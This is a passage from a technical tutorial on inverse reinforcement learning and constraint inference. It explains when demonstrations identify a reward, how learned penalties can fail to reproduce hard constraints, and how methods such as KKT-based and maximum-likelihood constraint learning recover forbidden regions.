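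Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm deciding how much to invest shows how much a short list of features can help. Productivity shocks in the model are exogenous, and without features the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. But the true reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. Once they supplied these three features, data from the two experts were enough to identify the weights exactly.

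### Almost indistinguishable experts

All these results assume that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of recordings, passing the rank test can mean very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) demonstrates this with a small example that has a good state, a bad state and two actions. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, taking one of them in the bad state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$.

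The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. But the opposite of the true reward, which favours the bad state, fits the first expert perfectly and, when $\beta$ is small, fits the second almost perfectly. With $\beta=0.01$ and the example's discount factor of 0.9, the second expert presses the harmful button about 49.8% of the time, while the opposite reward predicts 50.2%. Telling the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 50,000 recorded presses. In a third environment where the buttons have a large effect, a planner using the opposite reward heads for the bad state.

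Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reshapings that each environment leaves undetected. They also relax the goal by calling a reward *$\varepsilon$-transferable* to a set of environments if planning with it loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward in each of them. Two experts in sufficiently different environments guarantee this for any new dynamics if the learned reward fits both experts closely enough. A single expert can guarantee it only for small changes to the dynamics she acted under. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both found that a single entropy-regularised expert identifies the reward only up to reshaping.

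The guarantee for small changes may explain much of why learned costs work in practice, since a new start or goal often leaves the dynamics unchanged. It gives less reason to expect the same cost to work on a different arm.

### Choosing what to demonstrate next

Some demonstrations are much more informative than others, so it makes sense to choose which ones to collect. For the driver, another trip on A or B is of little use, while a choice between C and D would determine the length weight. If she took C on 60% of such trips, the weights would have to be about 0.49 for length and 1.18 for risk.

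Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice. They have in mind cases where changing the environment is cheap and demonstrations are expensive. A laboratory can easily alter the weight or friction of an object, for example, but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Their method works as follows:

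1. Collect demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, and fit the reward weights.
2. For each set of dynamics, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in the weights.
3. Compare this with the information already collected, and pick the dynamics that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.
4. Record the expert under those dynamics, fit the weights again, and return to step 2.

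Step 2 uses the curvature of the best achievable value as a function of the weights. In the route example, the curvature for A and B is zero in the direction where both weights rise together, so the method would select C and D next.

Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks in proportion to one over the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the weights the expert's behaviour can reveal. Adding more dynamics lengthens step 1 but doesn't change the rate. The guarantee requires that step 1 uses at most half of the demonstrations and that no round collects too many. For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that no available dynamics reveal, which more data from that set can't remove.

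The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, where the method without step 1 did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The theorems don't cover that version. The full method, which used a third of its demonstrations for step 1, caught up only after about 60. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the places she can reach.

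In another test, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and 10 sets of dynamics with 20 states and 5 actions. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new sets of dynamics. For comparison, they included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which searches for environments where the current reward is likely to perform worst.

| Method | Worst loss (×100), training dynamics all very different | Worst loss (×100), some similar and some very different |
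|---|---|---|
| Active choice without step 1 | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with step 1 | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy cloned under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing the dynamics helps most when many of the available ones are redundant. When they are all very different, almost any varied selection works, and the gain over simply cycling through them is small. More surprisingly, a reward learned under a single set of dynamics transferred worse than a cloned policy (last two rows), which contradicts the usual claim that rewards generalise better.

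The test put the single-environment reward at a disadvantage, though, because its features only recorded which state and action occurred and so placed no limit on how the reward could be reshaped. A cost built from length and risk can go wrong in far fewer ways. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of learning a cost depends on having either varied demonstrations or restrictive features, and can disappear when both are missing.

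All the experts in these tests were programs that acted optimally, and the method was given their degree of randomness. An operator whose robot arm suddenly weighs twice as much would need time to adjust, and her early recordings would be far from optimal. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. They leave larger problems and rewards learned by neural networks for later work.

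### When the true cost is not among the candidates

The results above mostly assume that the true cost belongs to the family the analyst is searching. For example, Wang and colleagues assume in their 2026 consistency proof that the true cost is a weighted sum of features known in advance. Rolland and colleagues' first test allows any reward on the chosen states and actions, but those states must still include whatever the expert cares about. If the assumption is false, demonstrations can identify a unique cost that is wrong.

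The driver example can show this even when no feature is missing. Suppose her true cost has a weight of 0.49 on length and 0.296 on the square of risk, but the analyst assumes that cost is linear in risk. All four routes from A to D have a risk of either 1 or 3, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The linear cost therefore fits both sets of choices perfectly, with unique weights of 0.49 on length and 1.18 on risk.

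Now she can take a shortcut of length 6 with a risk of 5, or a detour of length 16 with a risk of 1. The linear cost predicts that she takes the shortcut 54% of the time, but under her true cost she takes it 10% of the time.

The extensions to imperfect experts don't solve this problem because they measure both the expert's mistakes and the planner's losses against a reward inside the assumed family. In the example, the linear cost exactly predicts the driver's choices on the four routes, so the extra error term would be zero.

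A few trips with a risk of 5 would expose the mistake, because no pair of linear weights could match all three sets of choices. An analyst who plans to use a cost on risky roads therefore needs some recordings from risky roads, even if the weights already seem settled.

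## Why can a learned cost penalty break a hard constraint?

An expert driving a delivery robot through a warehouse goes 2 metres out of her way to avoid a zone that the robot must never enter. If each metre of travel costs 1, her detour shows only that entering the zone costs at least 2. Suppose the learned penalty for entering is 5. In a second warehouse, going round the zone adds 8 metres, so the planner sends the robot through it because 5 is less than 8, although the expert would still have gone round.

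The learned cost gives the right route whenever the detour is shorter than 5 metres, so tests in warehouses similar to the first wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding a safety margin to the penalty only raises the detour length at which the planner breaks the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the expert gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid a state, and the learner sets the penalty for entering it to $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is any positive margin. If avoiding the state means giving up $1+2\eta$ in a new environment, the planner enters it. A learned constraint would rule the state out whatever the rewards were.

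### One limit and three goals

Limits on continuous quantities, such as speed or tilt, cause the same problem. Suppose an expert picks a number $x$ as close as possible to a goal $g$, but may not go above 1:

$$\min_x\;(x-g)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le1.$$

With $g=1.5$ she picks 1. The slope of her cost there is $2(1-1.5)=-1$, so the Lagrange multiplier of the limit is 1.

An analyst who doesn't know about the limit might suppose that she simply dislikes large values of $x$, and add a term $wx$ to the cost. For $x=1$ to minimise $(x-1.5)^2+wx$, the derivative $2(x-1.5)+w$ must be zero there, which gives $w=1$. The learned weight equals the multiplier because the new term has to push back exactly as hard as the limit did. It explains the recording perfectly, but for other goals it makes the planner choose $x=g-0.5$:

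| Goal $g$ | Expert's choice | Multiplier | Choice with the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The planner goes far beyond the limit when the goal is distant and holds back unnecessarily when it is near. The limit is 1 in every row, but for any goal above 1 the multiplier is $2(g-1)$, so it depends on how much the expert would gain by crossing the limit in that task.

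A second demonstration doesn't repair the learned cost. The recording with $g=3$ requires $w=4$, while the one with $g=1.5$ requires $w=1$. Minimising the squared residuals gives $w=2.5$, and the planner then chooses 1.75 for $g=3$ and 0.25 for $g=1.5$, both of which are wrong. The analyst could at least tell from the poor fit that something is missing, which a single demonstration would not reveal.

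Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the same practice in neural network training, where engineers often add a requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. They prove that in a convex problem the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum if each weight equals the Lagrange multiplier of its constraint. But the right weights are rarely known in advance, and weights that work for one problem often fail on another.

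If the problem isn't convex, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same answer as the hard constraint. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the task is to choose an angle $x$ between 0° and 90° that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight $c$ changes the task to minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at 90°, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and for any $c$ above 1 it is at 0°.

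Methods that use only the stationarity condition can miss this problem. With $c\approx0.577$, the derivative of the penalised cost is zero at 30°, so inverse KKT would give a perfect fit. But 30° is the angle with the *highest* penalised cost, and a planner given this cost would go to 90°.

### Penalties that start at the limit

If the analyst knows where the limit is, a better penalty is $w\max(0,x-1)$, which is zero up to the limit and then rises linearly. The planner no longer stops short of the near goal at 0.5, because the penalty there is zero. Just above the limit, the slope of the total cost is $2(1-g)+w$. The planner stays at 1 only if this slope isn't negative, so $w$ must be at least $2(g-1)$, the multiplier of the new task. For $g=3$, $w$ must therefore be at least 4. With $w=1$, the planner chooses 2.5, as before.

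Control engineers call this an *exact penalty*, because a finite weight can reproduce the constrained answer exactly. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, restate the classical result for optimal control that if the weight on each limit is at least as large as the limit's multiplier, any solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one. If a weight equals its multiplier, the penalised problem can also have other solutions. For example, if the cost is $-2x$, the limit is 1 and the weight is 2, every $x$ from 1 upwards has a total cost of $-2$, so a planner could return any of them. With a weight slightly above 2, only $x = 1$ minimises the total cost.

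Unfortunately, inverse optimal control tends to find the smallest weight that works. Rickenbach and colleagues prove that, for perfect demonstrations, adding exact penalties to inverse KKT leaves the estimates of the other weights unchanged. Their proof also shows that the penalty weight on an active limit comes out equal to the multiplier in the demonstrated task. In the example this weight is 1, and it fails for every goal above 1.5. (Rickenbach and colleagues use the penalties to estimate the other weights more accurately, rather than to plan new trajectories.)

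When there are several distinct ways to do a task, even a weight well above the multiplier may be too small. The multiplier measures what the expert would gain from a slight violation, but a planner also evaluates large ones. In the angle example, the multiplier is about 0.58, and an exact penalty with any weight above that makes 30° better than 31°. To make 30° better than 90°, the weight has to be at least 1.73, three times the multiplier. Similarly, in the warehouse, the cost of entering the zone has to exceed the cost of the whole detour.

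Some engineers prefer a quadratic penalty, $w\max(0,x-1)^2$, because it is smooth and gradient-based planners handle it easily. If the goal lies beyond the limit, the planner then chooses

$$x=1+\frac{g-1}{1+w}.$$

For $g=3$, weights of 1, 9 and 99 give 2, 1.2 and 1.02. No finite weight gives the limit of 1, because the quadratic penalty has zero slope there and doesn't push the planner back until it has crossed. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (2022) notes that in many constrained problems the gradient of the objective isn't zero at any permitted point, and that the usual remedy is to use the exact, non-smooth penalty instead.

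A tiny violation may be harmless. An engineer could also allow for a small overshoot by setting the cup's limit at 14 degrees instead of 15, but the right margin depends on the task. With a weight of 9, the overshoot is 0.2 when $g=3$ and 1.0 when $g=11$.

*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) compares linear and quadratic penalties on a neural network that must classify handwritten digits while keeping its reconstruction error for each image within a limit. For every configuration of the quadratic penalty except one, the network classified more accurately and satisfied more of the constraints with some linear penalty. In the exception, training with the quadratic penalty largely ignored the constraints. These results are what we would expect from the formula, though the experiment didn't test planning.

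### Recomputing the multiplier

Since the multiplier changes from task to task, one solution is to compute it afresh each time. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the *Lagrangian approach*, which raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is room to spare. For $g=3$, let the planner start with the learned weight of 1 and, after each attempt, add the amount by which $x$ exceeds 1:

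| Attempt | Weight | Planner's choice of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 3.625 | 1.19 |

The weight converges to 4 and the choice to 1. (The early attempts break the limit, so a robot would have to finish the calculation before moving.)

Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. With every fixed weight they tried, the classifier either fell short of 70% or overshot it and lost accuracy. The Lagrangian approach hit the target for a wide range of step sizes. It also solved the problem with the angle, but only with a more elaborate update rule that damps oscillations.

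However, this procedure requires knowing that the limit is 1, and the learned cost doesn't contain that number. A weight of 1 on $x$ could come from a limit of 1 and a goal of 1.5, or from a limit of 7 and a goal of 7.5. Liu and colleagues consider learning an ordinary reward first and then extracting the constraint from it. They point out that this requires the optimal multiplier, and that finding it is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. They therefore doubt that the indirect route would be simpler than learning the constraint directly, although they think it deserves more study.

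Keeping the limit as an explicit number also makes the system easier for other people to check. If an engineer changes the cup's maximum lean from 15 to 20 degrees, anyone who reads the settings can see that the rule is now weaker. Lowering a penalty weight from 5 to 4 also weakens the rule, but Ramirez and colleagues note that this can look like routine tuning.

### Can the learner just use a very large penalty?

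The failures so far come from weights that are too small, but some learning methods increase the weight. Suppose the features include an exact *violation indicator*, which is 1 if the robot enters the forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. If no demonstration enters the zone, the maximum-entropy gradient for this feature's weight is the model's probability of entering it, which is always positive. The likelihood therefore keeps improving as the weight grows, and only regularisation or the end of training stops the growth.

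In practice the weight can stop growing early. With a detour of 2 metres and a weight of $w$, the model's probability of entering the zone is $1/(1+e^{w-2})$, which is already below 5% at $w=5$, so a larger weight can hardly improve the fit. With ten demonstrations and a regulariser of $0.05w^2$, the learned weight is about 5, the value in the warehouse example. A thousand demonstrations raise it only to about 9, so the planner would take an 8-metre detour to avoid the zone but not a 10-metre one. One demonstration of a 12-metre detour would help far more than another thousand short ones.

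An engineer who trusts the indicator can replace the fitted weight with a much larger one, such as a million. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) similarly warns that, with the exact penalty used in its own algorithm's optimisation, a small weight may let the solution leave the permitted region, while a large one is likely to keep it inside. A large penalty also has an advantage over a hard constraint if someone knocks the cup to a lean of 17 degrees. A planner that may never exceed 15 degrees has no permitted plan from there, whereas one with a large penalty will still reduce the lean.

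This defence of penalties works when the engineer already knows the indicator, but then she could give the constraint to the planner directly, and there is little left to learn. If the indicator is unknown, she has to use a related feature, such as the time spent within a metre of the zone. The expert may well drive along the edge of the zone, so the demonstrations will have non-zero values for this feature, and the learned weight will be finite. Setting the weight to a million instead would keep the robot away from legal routes along the edge. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding out exactly what the rule forbids.

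### Rules that people trade off

For some rules, a finite penalty is the correct description. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, by Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. A system that learned the limit as a hard constraint would not speed, even on the way to hospital. Their method therefore learns a penalty for each state, action or feature, on top of a known reward for the ordinary task.

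Liu and colleagues use "soft constraint" in another sense, to mean a limit on an *average*. For example, a driver might be allowed an average of 6 seconds of speeding per trip, so one trip with 60 seconds is acceptable if the next nine have none. This limit stays fixed, and its multiplier changes with the task. Under Glazier and colleagues' definition, there is no limit, only a penalty for each violation, so a driver with enough emergencies could speed on every trip.

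Glazier and colleagues tested their method on grids of 81 squares. Each move cost 4, or slightly more on a diagonal, and each violation cost 50. In some tests, 10% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Such failures are another reason to use a soft penalty, because even a careful demonstrator may enter a forbidden square by accident. A method that assumes demonstrators never enter forbidden squares would then have to treat that square as allowed.

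With 100 demonstrations, Glazier and colleagues' method almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist. On hard constraints, it did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which learns only hard constraints. Glazier and colleagues didn't count the constraints their method missed, because demonstrations provide no evidence about squares that no sensible route would cross.

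The learned penalties were also tested on 50 new grids with different layouts. Agents that started with these penalties learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started from nothing. However, both kinds of agent received 50 fresh demonstrations on each new grid, so the test shows that old penalties are a useful starting point but doesn't show that they are safe to use alone. The penalty also outweighed 12 ordinary moves, and few detours on such a small grid are that long. The penalties therefore acted almost like hard constraints, and the test did little to explore when a planner would break them.

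A fixed penalty may not describe people's trade-offs very well either. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, argues that people under constraints often rely on rough heuristics. It combines the learned penalties with a psychological model in which a person's attention switches at random between aspects of the options until one option has a large enough lead. Under this model, the same person might obey a rule one day and break it the next, even though the penalty is the same.

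Many safety rules don't allow this kind of trade-off. Scobee and Sastry argue that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty. The driver on the way to hospital may be willing to exceed the speed limit, but she would not drive through a crowd, however much time it saved. If the demonstrations contain no emergencies, they alone may not show which rule is a penalty and which is a hard constraint, so someone has to decide.

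### How an ignored limit distorts the other weights

Overlooking a constraint also changes the rest of the learned cost. In the earlier example with an obstacle at 0.4, overlooking the obstacle halved the inferred ratio of the weights, from 3 to 1.5.

Noise can cause this error even when the analyst knows about every limit. If a camera reads 0.41 instead of 0.40, complementary slackness removes the obstacle from the calculation, and the inferred ratio drops to 1.44. Rickenbach and colleagues point out that, with continuous noise, a reading almost never falls exactly on the limit. Standard inverse KKT therefore behaves as if there were no limits.

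They compared three ways of dealing with this in simulation. The first is standard inverse KKT. The second treats any reading beyond the limit as if it were exactly on it, but doesn't correct readings that noise has moved back inside it. The third is their own method, which replaces the sharp corner of the exact penalty with the penalty's average over the noise. A limit then counts fully if the average reading is far beyond it, half as much if the average is exactly on it, and about 16% as much if the average is one standard deviation inside it.

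Rickenbach and colleagues tested a mass on a spring, an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a car, each with an upper limit on one control. The true weights were between 3 and 10. Each experiment used ten noisy demonstrations, and they ran it ten times. The table gives the average error in the weights when the noise was 5% of the average control signal.

| System | Standard inverse KKT | Readings beyond the limit moved onto it | Smoothed exact penalty |
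|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Car model | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

With almost no noise, all three methods had errors of 0.01 or less. The pendulum's error of 8.60 would result if the method kept the first of the true weights (10, 5 and 7) and set the other two to zero, since $\sqrt{5^2+7^2}\approx8.60$. For the car, the weights from standard inverse KKT were useless.

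The smoothed penalty was clearly better on two of the systems and slightly worse than the simple correction on the spring. It still worked when the analyst's figure for the car's length was wrong by up to 5%, with an error of 0.61. But these conditions were favourable, since the limits were linear and known, the true cost was among the candidates, and the method had to know how noisy the recordings were. Its estimates also remain biased.

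Even with noise-free data, a method that ignores constraints can fail to recover the cost weights. Chen, Baček and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints*, simulated a two-link arm that minimised a weighted sum of squared torques. They estimated the weights from 95 starting points along the trajectory, using the recovery matrix of Jin and colleagues, which does not account for inequality constraints. All 95 estimates were valid when no limit was active, but only 68 were valid when one joint had a speed limit, and 47 when both did.

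The estimates that remained valid were still accurate, so the recovery matrix failed fairly safely, by giving no answer. A version with multipliers for the limits gave accurate weights in all 90 attempts, whether or not any limits were active. This version handles only fixed upper and lower bounds on each variable, not obstacles, and Chen and colleagues warn that noise can reduce its accuracy.

### Avoidance or preference?

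Chou and colleagues raised a more basic objection to penalties in 2018. When an analyst treats a constraint as one more term in the cost, it is unclear whether the expert made a movement to avoid the penalty, to lower the cost she cares about, or both. In the example with the limit, she could have chosen 1 when the goal was 1.5 because she isn't allowed to go higher or because she dislikes high values. These explanations call for different plans when the goal is 0.5, because a dislike of high values should still affect the choice there, while the limit should not.

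The distinction between a penalty and a constraint matters most for robots that do several jobs. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, observe that different tasks may need different costs, while the safety constraints are often the same for all of them. A robot that carries tea in the morning and boxes in the afternoon may need to move faster with the boxes, but it must avoid people during both jobs. If the penalty for approaching people is learned as part of the cost of carrying tea, it may be far too small when the robot is carrying boxes on an urgent job. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that a reward can teach safe behaviour implicitly by penalising unsafe actions, but argues that safety has to be part of the inference itself if the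 reward is to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

In 2018, Chou and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by assuming the cost was known, so they only had to infer the constraint. Since people's cost functions are rarely known exactly, the 2020 paper allows some uncertainty about them. It writes out the KKT conditions for every demonstration, with one shared constraint and separate multipliers for each demonstration.

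Applying this to the two recordings, with goals of 1.5 and 3, gives a shared limit of 1 and multipliers of 1 and 4, which fit both choices exactly. The second recording rules out a penalty proportional to $x$, because no fixed weight fits both choices. But a penalty that starts at $x = 1$ and has a weight of 4 or more would fit both recordings just as well, and it would differ from a strict limit only for goals beyond 3.

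## How can hard constraints themselves be learned from demonstrations?

A demonstration reveals a hard constraint only when obeying it raises the expert's cost. Suppose she drives a route with a cost of 10, although the dynamics and every known rule allow one with a cost of 8. If she is good at minimising cost, a rule unknown to the analyst must forbid the lower-cost route. *Inverse constraint learning* looks for a rule that explains why she passed up all the lower-cost routes.

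A single refused route seldom shows where the forbidden part lies. Say the cheapest way across a warehouse floor leads through squares A and B, and the expert goes through C, D and E instead. At least one of A and B must be forbidden. On another errand she drives through A, so it must be B. With $O=1$ for a forbidden square and $O=0$ for an allowed one, the two recordings give

$$O_C=O_D=O_E=0,\qquad O_A+O_B\ge1,\qquad O_A=0,$$

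and therefore $O_B=1$.

The argument assumes that the cost is known. If she avoids B because the floor there is rough, but the assumed cost omits roughness, the analyst will infer a constraint that doesn't exist. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) defends this assumption for the many robot tasks where the goal is simply the shortest path or time.

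### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 2018:

1. Divide the space in which the constraint applies into a grid of cells.
2. For each demonstration, generate many trajectories with the same start and goal that obey the known rules and cost less.
3. Require every cell on a demonstration to be safe, and at least one cell on every cheaper trajectory to be unsafe.
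4. Solve an *integer programme*, a problem with whole-number unknowns, to find a 0 or 1 for every cell that meets all these requirements.

Step 2 uses *hit-and-run sampling*. A whole trajectory is one point in a space with one dimension for each state variable and control at each time step. The sampler starts at one such point, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it in the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. In the long run the samples spread evenly over the set. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the set is an ellipsoid, so solving a quadratic equation gives the two points where a line in the chosen direction meets the set's boundary. In harder problems the line may leave the set and re-enter it, and the sampler needs many more moves to spread out.

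A long lower-cost trajectory isn't very informative, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If a lower-cost variation moves only one point, that point's new position must be unsafe.

They illustrate the value of the lower-cost trajectories on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any data are used, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remain consistent with the data.

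| Demonstrations | Using the demonstrations alone | Using cheaper trajectories as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets disagree about two squares. No further task could show which set is correct, because any lower-cost route that passes through one of these squares also passes through the other, whatever the start and goal.

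Several sets of unsafe cells can fit the demonstrations, so it helps to know which cells are unsafe in all of them. The algorithm sets each cell to safe in turn and checks whether the integer programme still has a solution. If it doesn't, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This guarantee assumes that the grid lines follow the edge of the forbidden region and that each sampled trajectory has a recorded point in every cell it crosses. When a trajectory skips over a cell between two time steps, the algorithm can wrongly mark a safe neighbouring cell as unsafe.

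Even with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm may also be unable to identify all of a forbidden region. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, it must know that the states just before and after it are safe, so the unsafe state can be at most one time step's travel from the region's edge. If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step, the algorithm can identify only the outer 10 centimetres of a forbidden region, and often much less. Next to a long straight wall, for example, no shorter path enters the forbidden region at just one point, so shortest-path demonstrations can't prove that stretch unsafe. An analyst can estimate the rest by choosing the smoothest region that fits the data, which worked well in the experiments but isn't guaranteed to be correct.

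Imperfect demonstrators weaken the evidence further. If the expert's cost may be 10% above the minimum, a demonstration that costs 10 only rules out trajectories that cost less than about 9.1. For demonstrations by people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues instead gave each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. The probability was 1 if the trajectory cost less than 90% of the demonstration, and it fell steadily to zero as the cost rose to 100%. This experiment had the largest error of any they ran.

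The algorithm can also learn constraints on quantities other than position. In one test, a mobile robot crossed hilly ground, where it slips if the slope is too steep. From one demonstration, the algorithm recovered the slope limit of 0.05 exactly, although its grid had a line at that value.

The grid is the method's biggest weakness, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge, because ten cells per dimension make a hundred cells in two dimensions and a million in six. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) therefore adds a version that learns a few numbers describing a shape, such as the positions of a box's sides. This version scales much better, but it requires knowing the kind of shape in advance.

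### Finding the limit from the KKT conditions

In 2020, Chou and colleagues dropped the sampling and wrote out the KKT conditions for every demonstration, with one constraint shared across them. In the earlier example of an expert who picks a number close to her goal, she picks 1 when the goal is 1.5, and the multiplier is 1. By complementary slackness, the multiplier can be positive only if she is at the limit, so the limit is exactly 1. If her goal is 0.5, she picks 0.5 and the multiplier is zero. The limit could then be 0.5 or anything higher, so every number up to 0.5 is certainly safe, but no number is certainly unsafe.

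Obstacles make the calculation harder because they involve choices. To be outside a box, the robot must be beyond at least one of its faces. For each face, either the multiplier is zero or the trajectory touches that face. The method represents each choice with a variable that is 0 or 1, which makes the problem a *mixed-integer linear programme*, with both whole-number and continuous unknowns.

Many constraints may satisfy the conditions, so Chou and colleagues define two sets of states. The *guaranteed safe* set contains the states that every such constraint allows, and the *guaranteed unsafe* set contains those that every such constraint forbids. To test a state, the software adds the requirement that the state is unsafe and solves the programme again. If there is no solution, the state is guaranteed safe. Requiring the state to be safe instead tests whether it is guaranteed unsafe. If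 both versions have solutions, the demonstrations don't determine whether the state is safe. A planner can then stay inside the guaranteed safe set or, if that set is too small to reach the goal, at least avoid the guaranteed unsafe set.

These labels are correct because the real constraint satisfies the KKT conditions for every locally optimal demonstration, which makes it one of the consistent constraints. Any label shared by all the consistent constraints therefore holds for the real one too. This proof assumes that the real constraint belongs to the family of shapes that the programme searches. If the number of boxes needed is unknown, the method adds boxes until a solution exists, but this gives only a minimum number, and the guarantee can fail if the real constraint needs more.

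The proof also fails for suboptimal demonstrations. These don't satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the method looks for the constraint under which they violate the conditions least, which may not be the real one. Chou and colleagues think this is hard to fix because in general nobody knows how much a demonstration with a given extra cost will violate the conditions. In their experiments, the sets still tended to be conservative.

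The KKT method assumes only that demonstrations are locally optimal, which is a weaker assumption than the 2018 method makes, but it can reveal less about the constraints. In one example, demonstrations bend around a block, but a wall with no thickness would also make them locally optimal, since no small change could shorten them. The method therefore finds no area that is guaranteed unsafe. If the demonstrations could be assumed globally optimal, shorter routes further away would show that the obstacle had to fill a whole area.

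The most realistic test was a simulated bartender, a seven-joint arm that carries drinks to a customer. It had to keep the glass upright and avoid hitting the bar or the cabinet, coming too close to the customer, or making large sweeping movements that might seem aggressive. People gave five demonstrations in virtual reality. The method had to find 15 numbers from these: five for the furniture, six for the tilt of the glass and four for the space around the customer. It took 17.2 seconds and recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely, while Chou and colleagues' 2019 method, which learns such numbers by sampling lower-cost trajectories, failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. A planner then used the result to produce new safe movements. Since the human demonstrations were suboptimal, the guarantee didn't apply, so the test shows only that the method worked in this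 one set-up.

In a second test, a simulated quadrotor flew between buildings with a delicate load. The method learned 23 numbers from six computer-generated demonstrations in 19.4 seconds. It first represented the buildings as a single box, then added another because no solution existed with one.

### How much uncertainty about the cost is too much?

When the cost is uncertain, only the stationarity condition has to change, because it is the only condition that contains the cost. The software solves for the weights together with the limits, and marks a state as safe only if it is safe under every combination of cost and constraint that fits the demonstrations. In the quadrotor test, each cost weight could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 3.

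More uncertainty can only shrink the guaranteed sets, but the number of unknown weights turns out to be a poor measure of uncertainty. Chou and colleagues compared two families of costs on the same demonstrations around an obstacle:

- Two weights, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, each between −5 and 5.
- Twenty weights on different powers of the same movements, each between 0.001 and 5.

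The method recovered the obstacle perfectly with twenty weights but learned nothing with two, because negative weights describe a demonstrator who wants a *long* path and might make the same detour with no obstacle there. All the costs in the twenty-weight family penalise movement, so none of them can explain the detour without an obstacle.

The two-weight family has another problem, which Chou and colleagues don't discuss. It includes a weight of zero for both movements, which makes every path optimal, so no constraint is needed. The same happens in the number example. If the cost is $w(x-1.5)^2$ and the expert picks 1, the multiplier is $w$. Any positive $w$ puts the limit at 1, but $w=0$ makes the limit unnecessary. An analyst who is unsure of the size of the weights can still learn constraints if she is sure of their signs.

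### Choosing the most likely constraint

The guaranteed sets leave a planner stuck wherever the data are silent. Scobee and Sastry's 2019 method gives a best guess instead. It starts from the maximum-entropy model and gives every forbidden trajectory a probability of zero. For a constraint $C$ and a trajectory $\xi$ that obeys it,

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{-c(\xi)}}{Z_C},$$

where $Z_C$ adds up $e^{-c}$ over the permitted trajectories only. A stricter constraint makes $Z_C$ smaller and so makes everything that remains more probable.

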